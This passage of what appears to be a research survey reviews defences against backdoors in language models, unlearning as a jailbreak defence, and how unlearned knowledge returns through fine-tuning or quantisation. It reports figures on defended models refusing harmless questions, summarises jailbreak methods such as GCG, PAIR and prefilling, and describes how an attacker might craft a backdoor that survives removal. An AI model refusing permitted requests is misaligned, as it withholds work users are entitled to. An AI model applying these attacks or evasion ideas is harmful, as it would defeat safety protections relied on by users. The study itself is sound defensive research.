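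During the first stage, an extra term in the loss pulls the activations for the two triggers together in the model's final layer. If h is the activation for one triggered prompt, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for triggers 1 and 2, the term is

average over trigger 1 of (‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²) + average over trigger 2 of (‖h − μ₂‖² + ‖h − μ₁‖²).

Surprisingly, the defence also changes how the model responds to the attacker's trigger, which the defender never uses. In one example, the trigger "Current year 2024" originally made the model put "Aha" before its verdict on a film review. After the first stage, the same trigger produced "What can I say". After the second, the model gave the correct verdict with nothing added.

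Lin and colleagues call this backdoor aggregation, because the known and unknown triggers end up close together in plots of the final layer. The plots are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because activations in the final layer lead almost directly to the next word, so triggers that produce the same answer would probably cluster there anyway. In earlier layers, the triggers followed quite different paths.

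Better evidence comes from disabling attention heads one at a time. Before the defence, the attacker's backdoor in one Qwen model depended most on layer 18. After the defender planted new backdoors, the attacker's backdoor depended most on layer 4, as the new ones did, and disabling a single head in that layer reduced its attack success rate by about 94%. This suggests that the attacker's backdoor had come to rely on the same mechanism as the planted ones. The experiment doesn't show why, but one possibility is that the model had learned to answer "What can I say" to almost any out-of-place phrase.

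The main tests used film reviews. The triggers were the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage of old-fashioned verse. The table shows the average ASR across the three triggers.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

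The paper's headline ASR of 4.41% is the average of the last column, so it covers only one task and a harmless "Aha". Locphylax also reduced the ASR to between 0% and 8.25% for backdoors planted through human feedback or direct edits to the weights. Lin and colleagues report that clean accuracy and general ability stayed within 0.5% of the original model. In the film-review tests, average accuracy did not fall on any of the three models.

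Locphylax worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a specific string of words. On harmful requests with this trigger, Llama 3 still had an ASR of 23.1%. This would make sense if planting two odd phrases mainly teaches the model about odd phrases, but the test also used a different task, which may have contributed to the weaker result.

### Using planted backdoors to find the weights

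Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also plant backdoors, but only in copies of the suspect model. They use the copies to find the weights a backdoor is likely to occupy, then reset those weights in the original.

They began by examining a backdoored Llama 2 model. When they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention heads, the backdoor still worked. Undoing the changes to the MLPs removed it, but only when they did this in at least 12 consecutive layers. The backdoor even survived when they shuffled the changes between layers. It was therefore far more spread out than the one in the BadNets sign classifier, where a few groups of neurons responded to the trigger.

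The method makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy trains on 500 clean examples and the other trains on the same examples plus versions with a planted trigger and behaviour. The trigger, the behaviour and the clean examples differ between pairs. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's gives Δ, the change due to the poison. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out.

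Li and Kim then score each channel, a small group of weights within an MLP:

score = (average size of Δ) + λ · (average over pairs of copies of max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ))).

Each channel's score has two parts. The first is high if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is high if different backdoors change it in the same direction. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the 3% of channels with the highest scores were given new random values, and the model was then fine-tuned on 200 clean examples.

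| Model | Behaviour after the trigger | ASR before | Fine-tuning only | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Insults the user | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refuses to answer | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Insults the user | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Refuses to answer | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Insults the user | 57.8% | 45.5% | 3.6% |
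| CodeLlama 7B | Adds a fixed line of code | 67.4% | 64.1% | 2.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | Adds a fixed line of code | 76.3% | 71.2% | 3.2% |

The Llama and Mistral rows are averages over five attacks. The insult results on the smaller Llama are less informative than the refusal results, because three of the five insult attacks had an ASR below 14% to begin with. The researchers reset 8% of the channels in Mistral and the larger Llama, and in Mistral they also had to reset some attention heads. They say the best share of channels to reset varies by model and task. A defender would have to work it out without knowing the ASR.

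Li and Kim call the high-scoring channels a shared backdoor signature and compare it to the part of a virus that a vaccine teaches the body to recognise. Their tests only partly support this. Against one refusal backdoor, scoring channels only by the size of the change left an ASR of 10.3%, close to the full score's 10.7%, while scoring them only by agreement left 77.0%. The method therefore seems to work mainly by resetting the channels that poisoning changes most, whether or not different backdoors change them in the same way. Making several copies did help, lowering the ASR from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six.

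The signature also depends on the backdoor's behaviour. A signature built from insults worked well against insult backdoors with other triggers, but left a refusal backdoor with an ASR of 84.3%. One built from refusals reduced that ASR to 7.5%. "Without prior knowledge" therefore means without knowledge of the trigger. As with BEEAR, the defender still has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker wants.

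*Plato's Form* (2026) takes a similar approach with a method called ProtoPurify, which builds "prototypes" of backdoors from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It then finds the layers of the suspect model that most resemble the prototypes and suppresses the matching parts. The paper reports that, on two language models, ProtoPurify balanced removing backdoors and preserving ability better than six other defences. It also reports that clean models keep their abilities when treated, which matters because a defender who can't detect backdoors would have to treat every model.

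*Lethe* (2025) tries to remove unknown backdoors without planting any. It trains a second model on a small set of clean data, then merges that model's weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor.

### Do the explanations agree?

Lin and colleagues found that disabling one attention head could almost stop a backdoor, while Li and Kim found that the attention heads did not store the backdoor. These results are compatible because the two teams changed the heads in different ways. Li and Kim undid only the changes that poisoning had made, so the original heads could still detect the trigger and pass that information to the MLPs, where the link to the bad behaviour seems to be. Lin and colleagues stopped the head from selecting any particular token, so information about the trigger may never have reached the MLPs.

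For BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues compared different prompts with the same trigger and saw a single direction in the ninth layer. Lin and colleagues compared different triggers and saw different paths before the final layer. These findings may be compatible, because each trigger could have its own consistent direction. BEEAR would then work if the δ it finds is close enough to the attacker's, or if training against one δ also protects the model against others.

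Results differ more on how similar the planted and unknown backdoors need to be. Li and Kim's signature failed when the unknown backdoor caused a different kind of behaviour. Yet Bouger and colleagues suppressed a French backdoor by removing one that changed letter case, and Locphylax removed backdoors whose outputs were nothing like the planted "What can I say". The methods may explain the difference. Bouger and colleagues and Lin and colleagues train the model to respond normally to a trigger, which could also work on similar triggers, whatever behaviour they cause. Li and Kim instead reset weights, so they need to find the ones that produce the particular behaviour.

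If this is right, the first two methods should be weakest against unfamiliar triggers, and Li and Kim's method should be weakest against unfamiliar behaviours. The results with sentence structure and refusals fit this prediction, but those with fixed-sentence backdoors don't, because their triggers were entirely familiar. An experiment that varied the form of the trigger and the type of behaviour separately, on the same models, would help settle the question.

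### What an attacker could do

An attacker who expects the defender to plant and remove backdoors would want a backdoor that this process doesn't remove. In principle, they could measure how removing common backdoors changes a model's activations, then train a backdoor whose removal would require a very different change. Bouger and colleagues raise this possibility in their discussion of ethics but do not test it. A simpler attack might be enough, since a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence survived most removals in their experiments. A trigger based on sentence structure or topic might also differ enough from the defender's odd phrases for the backdoor to survive.

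The other papers on planting provide little evidence about such an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe one of their tests as adaptive, but its attacker only made the model begin with a refusal before giving the harmful answer. This tests whether Locphylax depends on the first few words, not whether a backdoor can avoid being drawn towards the planted ones. Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero on both models, but some older defences did the same on one model or the other, and the test used only 26 examples. Li and Kim tested five existing attacks, none of which targeted their method. *Plato's Form* reports good results against adaptive backdoors, but its method suppresses parts of the model that match a prototype rather than planting and removing a backdoor in the model itself.

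Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to evade BEEAR by making the trigger move the activations along several unrelated paths, so that no single δ captures them all. They argue that such an attack would be hard to design properly, because the attacker would have to optimise the backdoor against a defence that is itself an optimisation. They left this to future work.

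## Does unlearning harmful knowledge protect language models against jailbreaks?

Jailbreaks are language models' closest counterpart to adversarial examples because, unlike backdoors, they can work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

### How jailbreaks differ from adversarial examples

Some jailbreaks are found by the same kind of search that produces adversarial images. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose a string of tokens which, added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure! Here are". Other attacks don't use gradients. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works, and PAP phrases the request persuasively. People also write jailbreaks by hand, often as role play, such as the popular AIM prompt.

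Jailbreaks have no exact equivalent of robust accuracy within 8 brightness steps. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original so that its correct label doesn't change, but a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt, so its size has no natural limit.

The attacks also differ in what they achieve. An adversarial image causes an error, and a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign has no dangerous knowledge to delete. A jailbreak gets a language model to do something it is already capable of. If the model doesn't know how to make a certain poison, no prompt can get a working recipe out of it without supplying the missing knowledge. The main objection to unlearning as a defence for image classifiers, that there is nothing specific to unlearn, is therefore much weaker for jailbreaks.

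Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that unlearning harmful answers should block even jailbreaks the developer has never seen. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, which attackers can disguise in endless ways, but the harmful answers are much alike. When the researchers plotted the internal features of Llama 3.1, plain harmful questions formed one cluster and jailbreak versions formed others, while the harmful answers stayed together.

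### Making harmful answers unlikely

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, start from a model that already refuses plain harmful questions. They take harmful answers from a different, uncensored model, on the assumption that answers to the same question have much in common. Eraser then minimises

max(0, γ + L_f) + L_h + L_r.

- L_f is the log-probability of the harmful answer, given the question with random text before and after it. Lowering it amounts to gradient ascent, and the random text stands in for a jailbreak.
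- L_h is the divergence from the original model's answers to harmless questions about things mentioned in the harmful answers. Without this term, a model that had unlearned bomb-making could no longer list the ordinary uses of a common chemical.
- L_r is the divergence from the original model's refusals of the plain harmful questions.

Once L_f has fallen to −γ, the first term is zero and training continues on the other two, which gives the model time to recover. Lu and colleagues set γ to 2. If they average L_f over tokens, which seems likely with such a small threshold, the tokens of the harmful answer still have a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, at that point.

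Zhang and colleagues go much further with a method they call Safe Unlearning. If r is the probability of the harmful answer under the new model divided by its probability under the original, the loss is

a · log(1 + r^β) − b · log Pr(refusal | harmful question) − log Pr(good answer | harmless question),

where a, b and β are settings. The first term comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent. It pushes the harmful answer down with a strength proportional to r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this is 1/2 at the start and about 1/100 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before, so the push fades without a threshold. The refusal term gives the model something to say instead. Without it, the models answered harmful questions with strings like "useruseruser".

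### Results on new questions and new attacks

Lu and colleagues trained Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on the 520 harmful requests in the standard AdvBench collection. They tested it on those requests and on 417 new ones on the same topics. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the new requests, average accuracy on seven tests of general ability, and how often the model refused harmless questions about harmful topics, such as how to dissuade someone from a crime.

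| Training | AIM | AutoDAN | GCG | PAP | General ability | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 44.4% | 17.7% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 8.0% |
| Refusing known jailbreaks | 0% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 18.0% | 61.3% | 49.0% |
| Adversarial training | 5.8% | 24.9% | 5.3% | 65.2% | 63.2% | 29.3% |
| Eraser | 0.5% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 8.7% |

The model in the second row had trained on successful AIM, AutoDAN and GCG prompts, so PAP is the only attack it hadn't seen. Eraser did better against PAP and also refused far fewer harmless questions. The adversarial training searched for small changes to the numbers that represent words, which evidently did little to prepare the model for PAP's persuasive prompts. But Eraser had unlearned answers on every topic in the test, so these results don't show whether unlearning extends to topics outside the forget set.

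Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on 100 harmful questions, without any jailbreaks, and evaluating on 100 others. They drew the training questions at random from HarmBench, a deliberately diverse set, and mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to protect general ability. Supervised safety training used the same 100 questions but only taught the model to refuse them. The table compares it with three forms of unlearning on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights). RMU pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards a random vector, and Circuit Breaker pushes them to be at right angles to their original direction. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

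| Training | Hand-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Supervised safety training | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

A model that unlearns how to steal also becomes less able to explain how to build a bomb, which Zhang and colleagues call the ripple effect. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by little more than a point. Safe Unlearning worked about as well on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion weights, where it cut GCG's attack success rate from 53–65% to 5% or less.

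The main drawback of Safe Unlearning was that it made models refuse harmless questions. When those questions were worded to look dangerous (last column), Llama refused almost 30% of them, while Mistral, the other main model, refused only 7.2%. The baseline in the first row may be somewhat too easy to attack, because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can weaken a model's existing safety training.

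PAIR remained the most effective attack, with an attack success rate of 26% against Safe Unlearning on Mistral. Many of its successes were requests for persuasive articles defending a falsehood or an offensive view. There are so many ways to write such an article that unlearning a few of them removes little. In a wider test with 16 categories of risk, the ripple effect also failed on subtle bias and on requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. These failures fit the theory that unlearning works because harmful answers are similar to one another.

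Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, edit the weights directly instead of fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers. SafeLLM first scores the model's output for harm, using an outside classifier and the model's own judgement. It then finds the word that contributes most to the harm and the layer on which that word depends most. Finally, it looks for a change Δ to that layer's output weights that minimises

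‖ΔK_w − E‖², subject to ‖ΔK_c‖ ≤ θ‖K_c‖,

where K_w holds the layer's internal inputs when it produces the harmful word, E is the desired change in its output, and K_c holds inputs from harmless text. The constraint limits how much the edit affects harmless text, and the problem can be solved with a single formula.

On Llama 2, SafeLLM cut the attack success rate on a set of new jailbroken questions from 84.1% to 7.9%. The rate was 71.5% with supervised safety training and 24.5% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Results for Vicuna and GPT-J were similar. The figures for general ability are harder to trust, because GPT-J, a 2021 model that was never trained as an assistant, has a reported win rate of 92% on a test of helpful answers, far above Vicuna's 67%.

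### Has the model forgotten, or learned to refuse?

A low attack success rate can't establish that SafeLLM's forgetting is "irreversible", as Li and colleagues call it. Shankar and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representations behind it, and true forgetting, which amounts to exact unlearning. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

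Unlearning can make a jailbreak less effective even when it removes no harmful knowledge. Lu and colleagues showed this by running gradient ascent on random strings of tokens. The success rate of the AIM jailbreak fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, and the model's general ability fell by about two points. A model that gets worse at following instructions also gets worse at following harmful ones. When they ran the full Eraser method on random strings, both general ability and the jailbreak's success rate returned almost to their original levels. With real harmful answers, Eraser preserved general ability and reduced the success rate to 0.6%, so the content of the forget set matters.

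That still doesn't show the knowledge is gone. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of individual words after Safe Unlearning. In one harmful answer, the probability of the opening "Here are some steps" fell from 0.35 to about 2 in 100 billion, while the same kind of opening kept a probability of 0.93 after a question about business etiquette. The opening contains no dangerous knowledge, so the model must have learned to treat harmful requests differently. The researchers also asked 100 harmless questions that drew on facts from the unlearned answers, such as how a city's water supply works, and Llama 3.1 gave useful answers to 97 of them. This is good for users, but it means many of the facts remain and the model mostly stopped combining them for a harmful purpose.

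In the prefilling attacks, the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer. With supervised safety training, the model nearly always continued from those words, but after unlearning it never did. Unlearning must therefore affect the rest of the answer too, not just whether it starts with "I'm sorry".

Zhang and colleagues also cite perplexity, which rose from 1.7 to about 590,000 in Llama for harmful answers to new questions. But perplexity measures how unlikely one particular wording has become. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) taught a model facts about 200 fictional authors, then used gradient ascent on the facts about 20 of them together with ordinary training on the rest. The loss on answers about those 20 rose by 29.8, which multiplies perplexity by several trillion. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell by only 1.3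 points, so the model could still recognise answers it would hardly ever write.

Refusals can reveal what a model was supposed to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied three unlearning methods that rely on refusals. They identified the forgotten subject every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts, using only the retained data and the models' answers. A model that had never seen the subject should treat it like any other unfamiliar one, so a recognisable reaction suggests that the model learned to respond that way.

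Some evidence also suggests that jailbreaks bypass the parts of a model that unlearning changes. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) examined a model treated with Eraser. In the middle layers, the weights most involved in successful jailbreaks overlapped very little with those involved in plain harmful questions, which Eraser had targeted. The two sets of weights converged only in later layers, just before the harmful output. This fits the observation that different prompts lead to similar answers, but also suggests Eraser blocked some routes to the answer and left others open.

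### Asking the same question in different ways

A direct test of suppression is to reword a question and see whether the knowledge comes back. Jang, Hossain and colleagues did this for eight unlearning methods on three model families in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), using the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They rephrased the questions, translated them, removed technical terms or added irrelevant text, none of which gives the model the answer.

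The methods differed greatly in how well they resisted reworded prompts. ELM, which is designed to erase a concept while keeping the model fluent, lowered accuracy from 66.5% to about 30% (guessing would give 25%). One simple change to the prompt raised it to 57.3%, leaving the model with more than three-quarters of its original advantage over guessing. No other method showed a comparable recovery. Rewording hardly changed accuracy for RMU, Representation Rerouting (also called Circuit Breaker) or a projection method called PB&J, and all three preserved most of the models' general ability. Four others also resisted rewording, but they had reduced the models' general ability, which may partly explain the resistance.

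Jang and colleagues checked these results in two more ways. They compared the model's scores for the letters A to D, in case the correct answer was available to the model but missing from its written output. The scores mostly agreed with the written answers. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the correct answer from the model's activations. For ELM, the probes did well once the prompt had been changed, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model. For RMU, the probes recovered nothing useful.

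RMU's result is hard to interpret. Only about 40% of its answers were a single valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses, which gave an overall accuracy of about 30%. The valid answers may have been to easier questions, but their accuracy could also mean that some knowledge survives. The probes can't rule this out, because RMU scrambles the activations they read. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capability from RMU models by making small changes to the models, so RMU had not removed most of it.

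They also found that jailbreaks earlier work had reported as useless against unlearning can succeed when applied carefully. A failed attack may therefore reflect the attacker's effort more than the model's resistance. Results also depend on how attacks are scored. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs three jailbreaks against five unlearning methods and counts an attack as successful if the correct letter has the highest score of the four. This prevents a refusal or a badly formatted answer from hiding knowledge, but random guessing would give an ASR of 25%.

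WMDP, a multiple-choice test, measures whether a model can pick out a fact, while HarmBench, a jailbreak test, measures whether it will write a harmful answer. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

### Unlearning compared with other defences

Łucki and colleagues question whether unlearning differs fundamentally from safety training. Zhang and colleagues' results with DPO, a standard form of safety training, support this doubt. DPO's effect depended on a setting that controls how far it separates refusals from harmful answers. With a mild setting, hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 24.1% of the time on new questions. With a strong one, they succeeded 0.2% of the time, about as rarely as with unlearning, but the model refused 35.6% of the harmless questions. Lowering the probability of harmful answers seems to matter more than whether a method counts as unlearning.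 Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, similarly treat unlearning as the part of alignment that removes unwanted behaviour.

Unlearning's advantage over supervised training also shrinks when the supervised training includes jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues compared several defences on a fixed set of 70,000 prompts made with six attack methods. The refusal figures again show how often models refuse harmless questions that look dangerous.

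| Training | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Harmless refused, Llama 2 | Harmless refused, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 16.4% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Refusing known jailbreaks | 15.2% | 15.1% | 36.4% | 6.0% |
| Eraser | 14.8% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.5% | 15.7% | 27.8% | 5.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 11.2% | 14.8% | 29.8% | 5.6% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 12.2% | 22.4% | 1.6% |

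On Llama 3, Eraser and Safe Unlearning barely helped and did slightly worse than supervised training on jailbreaks. The original papers reported very different results. Wang and colleagues may have used a gentler version of Safe Unlearning, since theirs made Llama 3 refuse only 5.4% of the harmless questions, while Zhang and colleagues' made Llama 3.1 refuse 29.6%. It is hard to know how much of the ripple effect depends on settings until someone tests both versions on the same model against the same attacks.

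JPU, Wang and colleagues' own method, is called unlearning but has much in common with adversarial training. It solves

min over weights of max over attack strategies of (harm along the jailbreak's path) + λ · (loss on ordinary text).

The method keeps a pool of jailbreaks, picks those that work, and varies them to make new ones. It then traces which weights lead the model to say "Sure" and trains those weights so that the model refuses instead. The attack success rate was clearly higher when Wang and colleagues froze the pool instead of updating it.

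Easley and Farquhar change how the model interprets a request rather than trying to remove knowledge. Their method, LIRA, trains the model to respond to a disguised harmful request as the original model responds to the plain version, usually by refusing. LIRA updates the weights only through the model's processing of the request, not its processing of the answer. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to get around the defence and training the middle layers to block these attempts.

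They tested two attacks on Gemma 2 (9 billion weights). One, PEZ, searches for 60 tokens of real text. The other changes the numbers that represent the tokens and doesn't have to turn them back into text, so it is the closest equivalent to an attack on pixels.

| Training | ASR of PEZ | ASR of the attack on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.1% | 95.3% |
| Gradient ascent with training on harmless data | 44.5% | 93.9% |
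| Circuit Breaker | 22.2% | 93.7% |
| LIRA | 19.0% | 75.0% |
| AdLIRA | 1.5% | 49.2% |

Simple unlearning helped little against PEZ and hardly at all against the stronger attack. Users cannot carry out that attack through an ordinary chat window, so it gives an upper limit on the risk. AdLIRA almost stopped PEZ without refusing more harmless requests or noticeably lowering the MMLU score. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in the model and merely "rendered inexpressible".

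The same approach worked on a backdoor modelled on the one in *Sleeper Agents* that makes a model write insecure code. The defender didn't know the trigger and planted a different one that led to similar code. AdLIRA then lowered the rate of insecure code by 73 percentage points, to about the level of a model without the backdoor, while gradient ascent with ordinary training had no effect. As with BEEAR, the defender had to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

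Defences that don't try to remove knowledge have also done well on newer models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to keep their activations stable when someone disguises a request. It tests each defended model against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks for that model. On harmful requests absent from the attacker's training, the ASR fell from 100% to 0% for Qwen3 with 8 billion weights and from 97% to 0% for Phi-4-reasoning. For the smaller Qwen3, with 1.7 billion weights, the ASR was still 14%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Eraser or Safe Unlearning, which were tested on older models against weaker attackers.

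## Does the unlearned behaviour come back?

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) in the experiments so far were measured immediately after unlearning, but models rarely stay unchanged. Their owners fine-tune them for new tasks or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and some developers release the weights for anyone to change. When a small amount of further training brings back unlearned behaviour or knowledge, researchers call it "relearning".

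Image classifiers and language models often relearn unlearned behaviour easily. Tests on classifiers retrain a repaired model on a few poisoned images, while many tests on language models retrain on text that doesn't contain the forgotten facts.

### A few poisoned images are often enough

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted backdoors in ResNet-18 networks by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images). They removed the backdoors with several defences, then briefly fine-tuned each repaired network on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. The table shows the ASR before and after this fine-tuning.

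| Network | BadNets patch (5 poisoned images) | Blended (1) | Trigger that varies by image (10) | Poison with correct labels (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Repaired using the real trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
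| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

Five patched images were too few to teach the BadNets backdoor to a network that had never had one, so the repaired networks that reached 100% must have kept something from the original attack. FT-SAM and PAM are meant to make repairs last longer.

Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images low because ten BadNets images would have noticeably raised the ASR of a clean network too. The experiment therefore shows that a repaired network takes less poison to backdoor than a clean one. The backdoor returned less reliably in a larger network, ResNet-50, where the ASR after I-BAU and retuning was 17.9% for BadNets and 23.7% for the correctly labelled poison.

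More recent defences have improved on this, at some cost. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, again using one to five poisoned images. These are the averages:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after the defence | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
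| Training on the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The paper that introduces BI-BAU reports that the method comes close to what a defender could achieve by training on the real trigger with correct labels. Even that ideal repair sometimes fails, and the attack success rate went back up to 70.8% for an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass.

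The two papers' results for PAM differ. For the BadNets patch, Min and colleagues report an ASR of 3.9% after retuning, while Zhu and colleagues report 58.1%. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues mixed in clean images amounting to 0.02% of the training set, or ten images instead of about 1,000. If that figure isn't a misprint, their test was much harsher. PAM also depends on a step size that its inventors set separately for different attacks.

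### Language models can relearn from unrelated text

The simplest test for a language model is to train it on the forget set again. Any model can learn facts from text that contains them, so only the speed of recovery is informative. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on Llama 2 models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, a gentler variant, recovered the facts quickly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed recovery but didn't match retraining.

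If a model recovers unlearned answers after training on text that doesn't contain them, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge was never removed. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, describe two earlier examples. In one, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In the other, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn the answers to business questions, then recovered them by training it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes Deeb and Roger's work somewhat differently, as training on part of the forget set to recover the rest.

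The usual explanation was that text on a related topic jogs the model's memory. Yoon and colleagues found that sentence form matters more. They made Llama 2 (7 billion weights) unlearn ten of 200 fictional authors, then asked for the authors' full names from their birthplaces and dates of birth. They counted an answer as recovered only if it contained the exact name, which a model couldn't guess. Before asking, they trained the unlearned model on one of two sets:

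- Other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born.
- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

Training on questions about different authors restored the forgotten names much more effectively than training on material about the same authors, even though that material contained the names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored the names within a few updates, while the same-author material recovered nothing. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but it was more vulnerable to relearning, and the name questions could restore the names completely.

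They also re-examined an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which had concluded that related topics matter most. In BLUR, larger training sets had received more updates, so the effect of topic could not be separated from the effect of more training. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as text about the characters. That result needs some caution because BLUR's score measures overlap with the original model's wording, so a model that produces gibberish after gradient ascent could score higher just by writing normal sentences again.

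Not every method is this fragile. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with its method, JensUn++, didn't return when three models with 3 to 9 billion weights were trained further on the retain set. This is a mild test, since an attacker could choose more effective training data, but many older methods might fail it.

These experiments tested the unlearning of facts. There is less evidence on whether unrelated training revives a language model's backdoor, though it did in the pirate-trained sleeper agents.

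### Lower precision can undo unlearning without any training

Developers often quantise a language model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation can restore unlearned text. They made models unlearn the Harry Potter novels, gave them the start of a passage and measured how closely the continuation matched the book.

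| Model | Full precision | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on other text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, staying close to the original on other text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

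At 4 bits, the model in the fourth row recovered 89% of the original model's score at the same precision. Across the methods that try to preserve general ability, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Gradient ascent alone seems to resist quantisation, but it also reduced the model's knowledge of the retain set to zero.

The cause is rounding. Quantisation to N bits replaces each weight w with

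Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 1. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding points, the change has a 4% chance of altering the rounded value at 4 bits and a 64% chance at 8 bits. Most of the small changes made by unlearning therefore disappear at 4 bits, so the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

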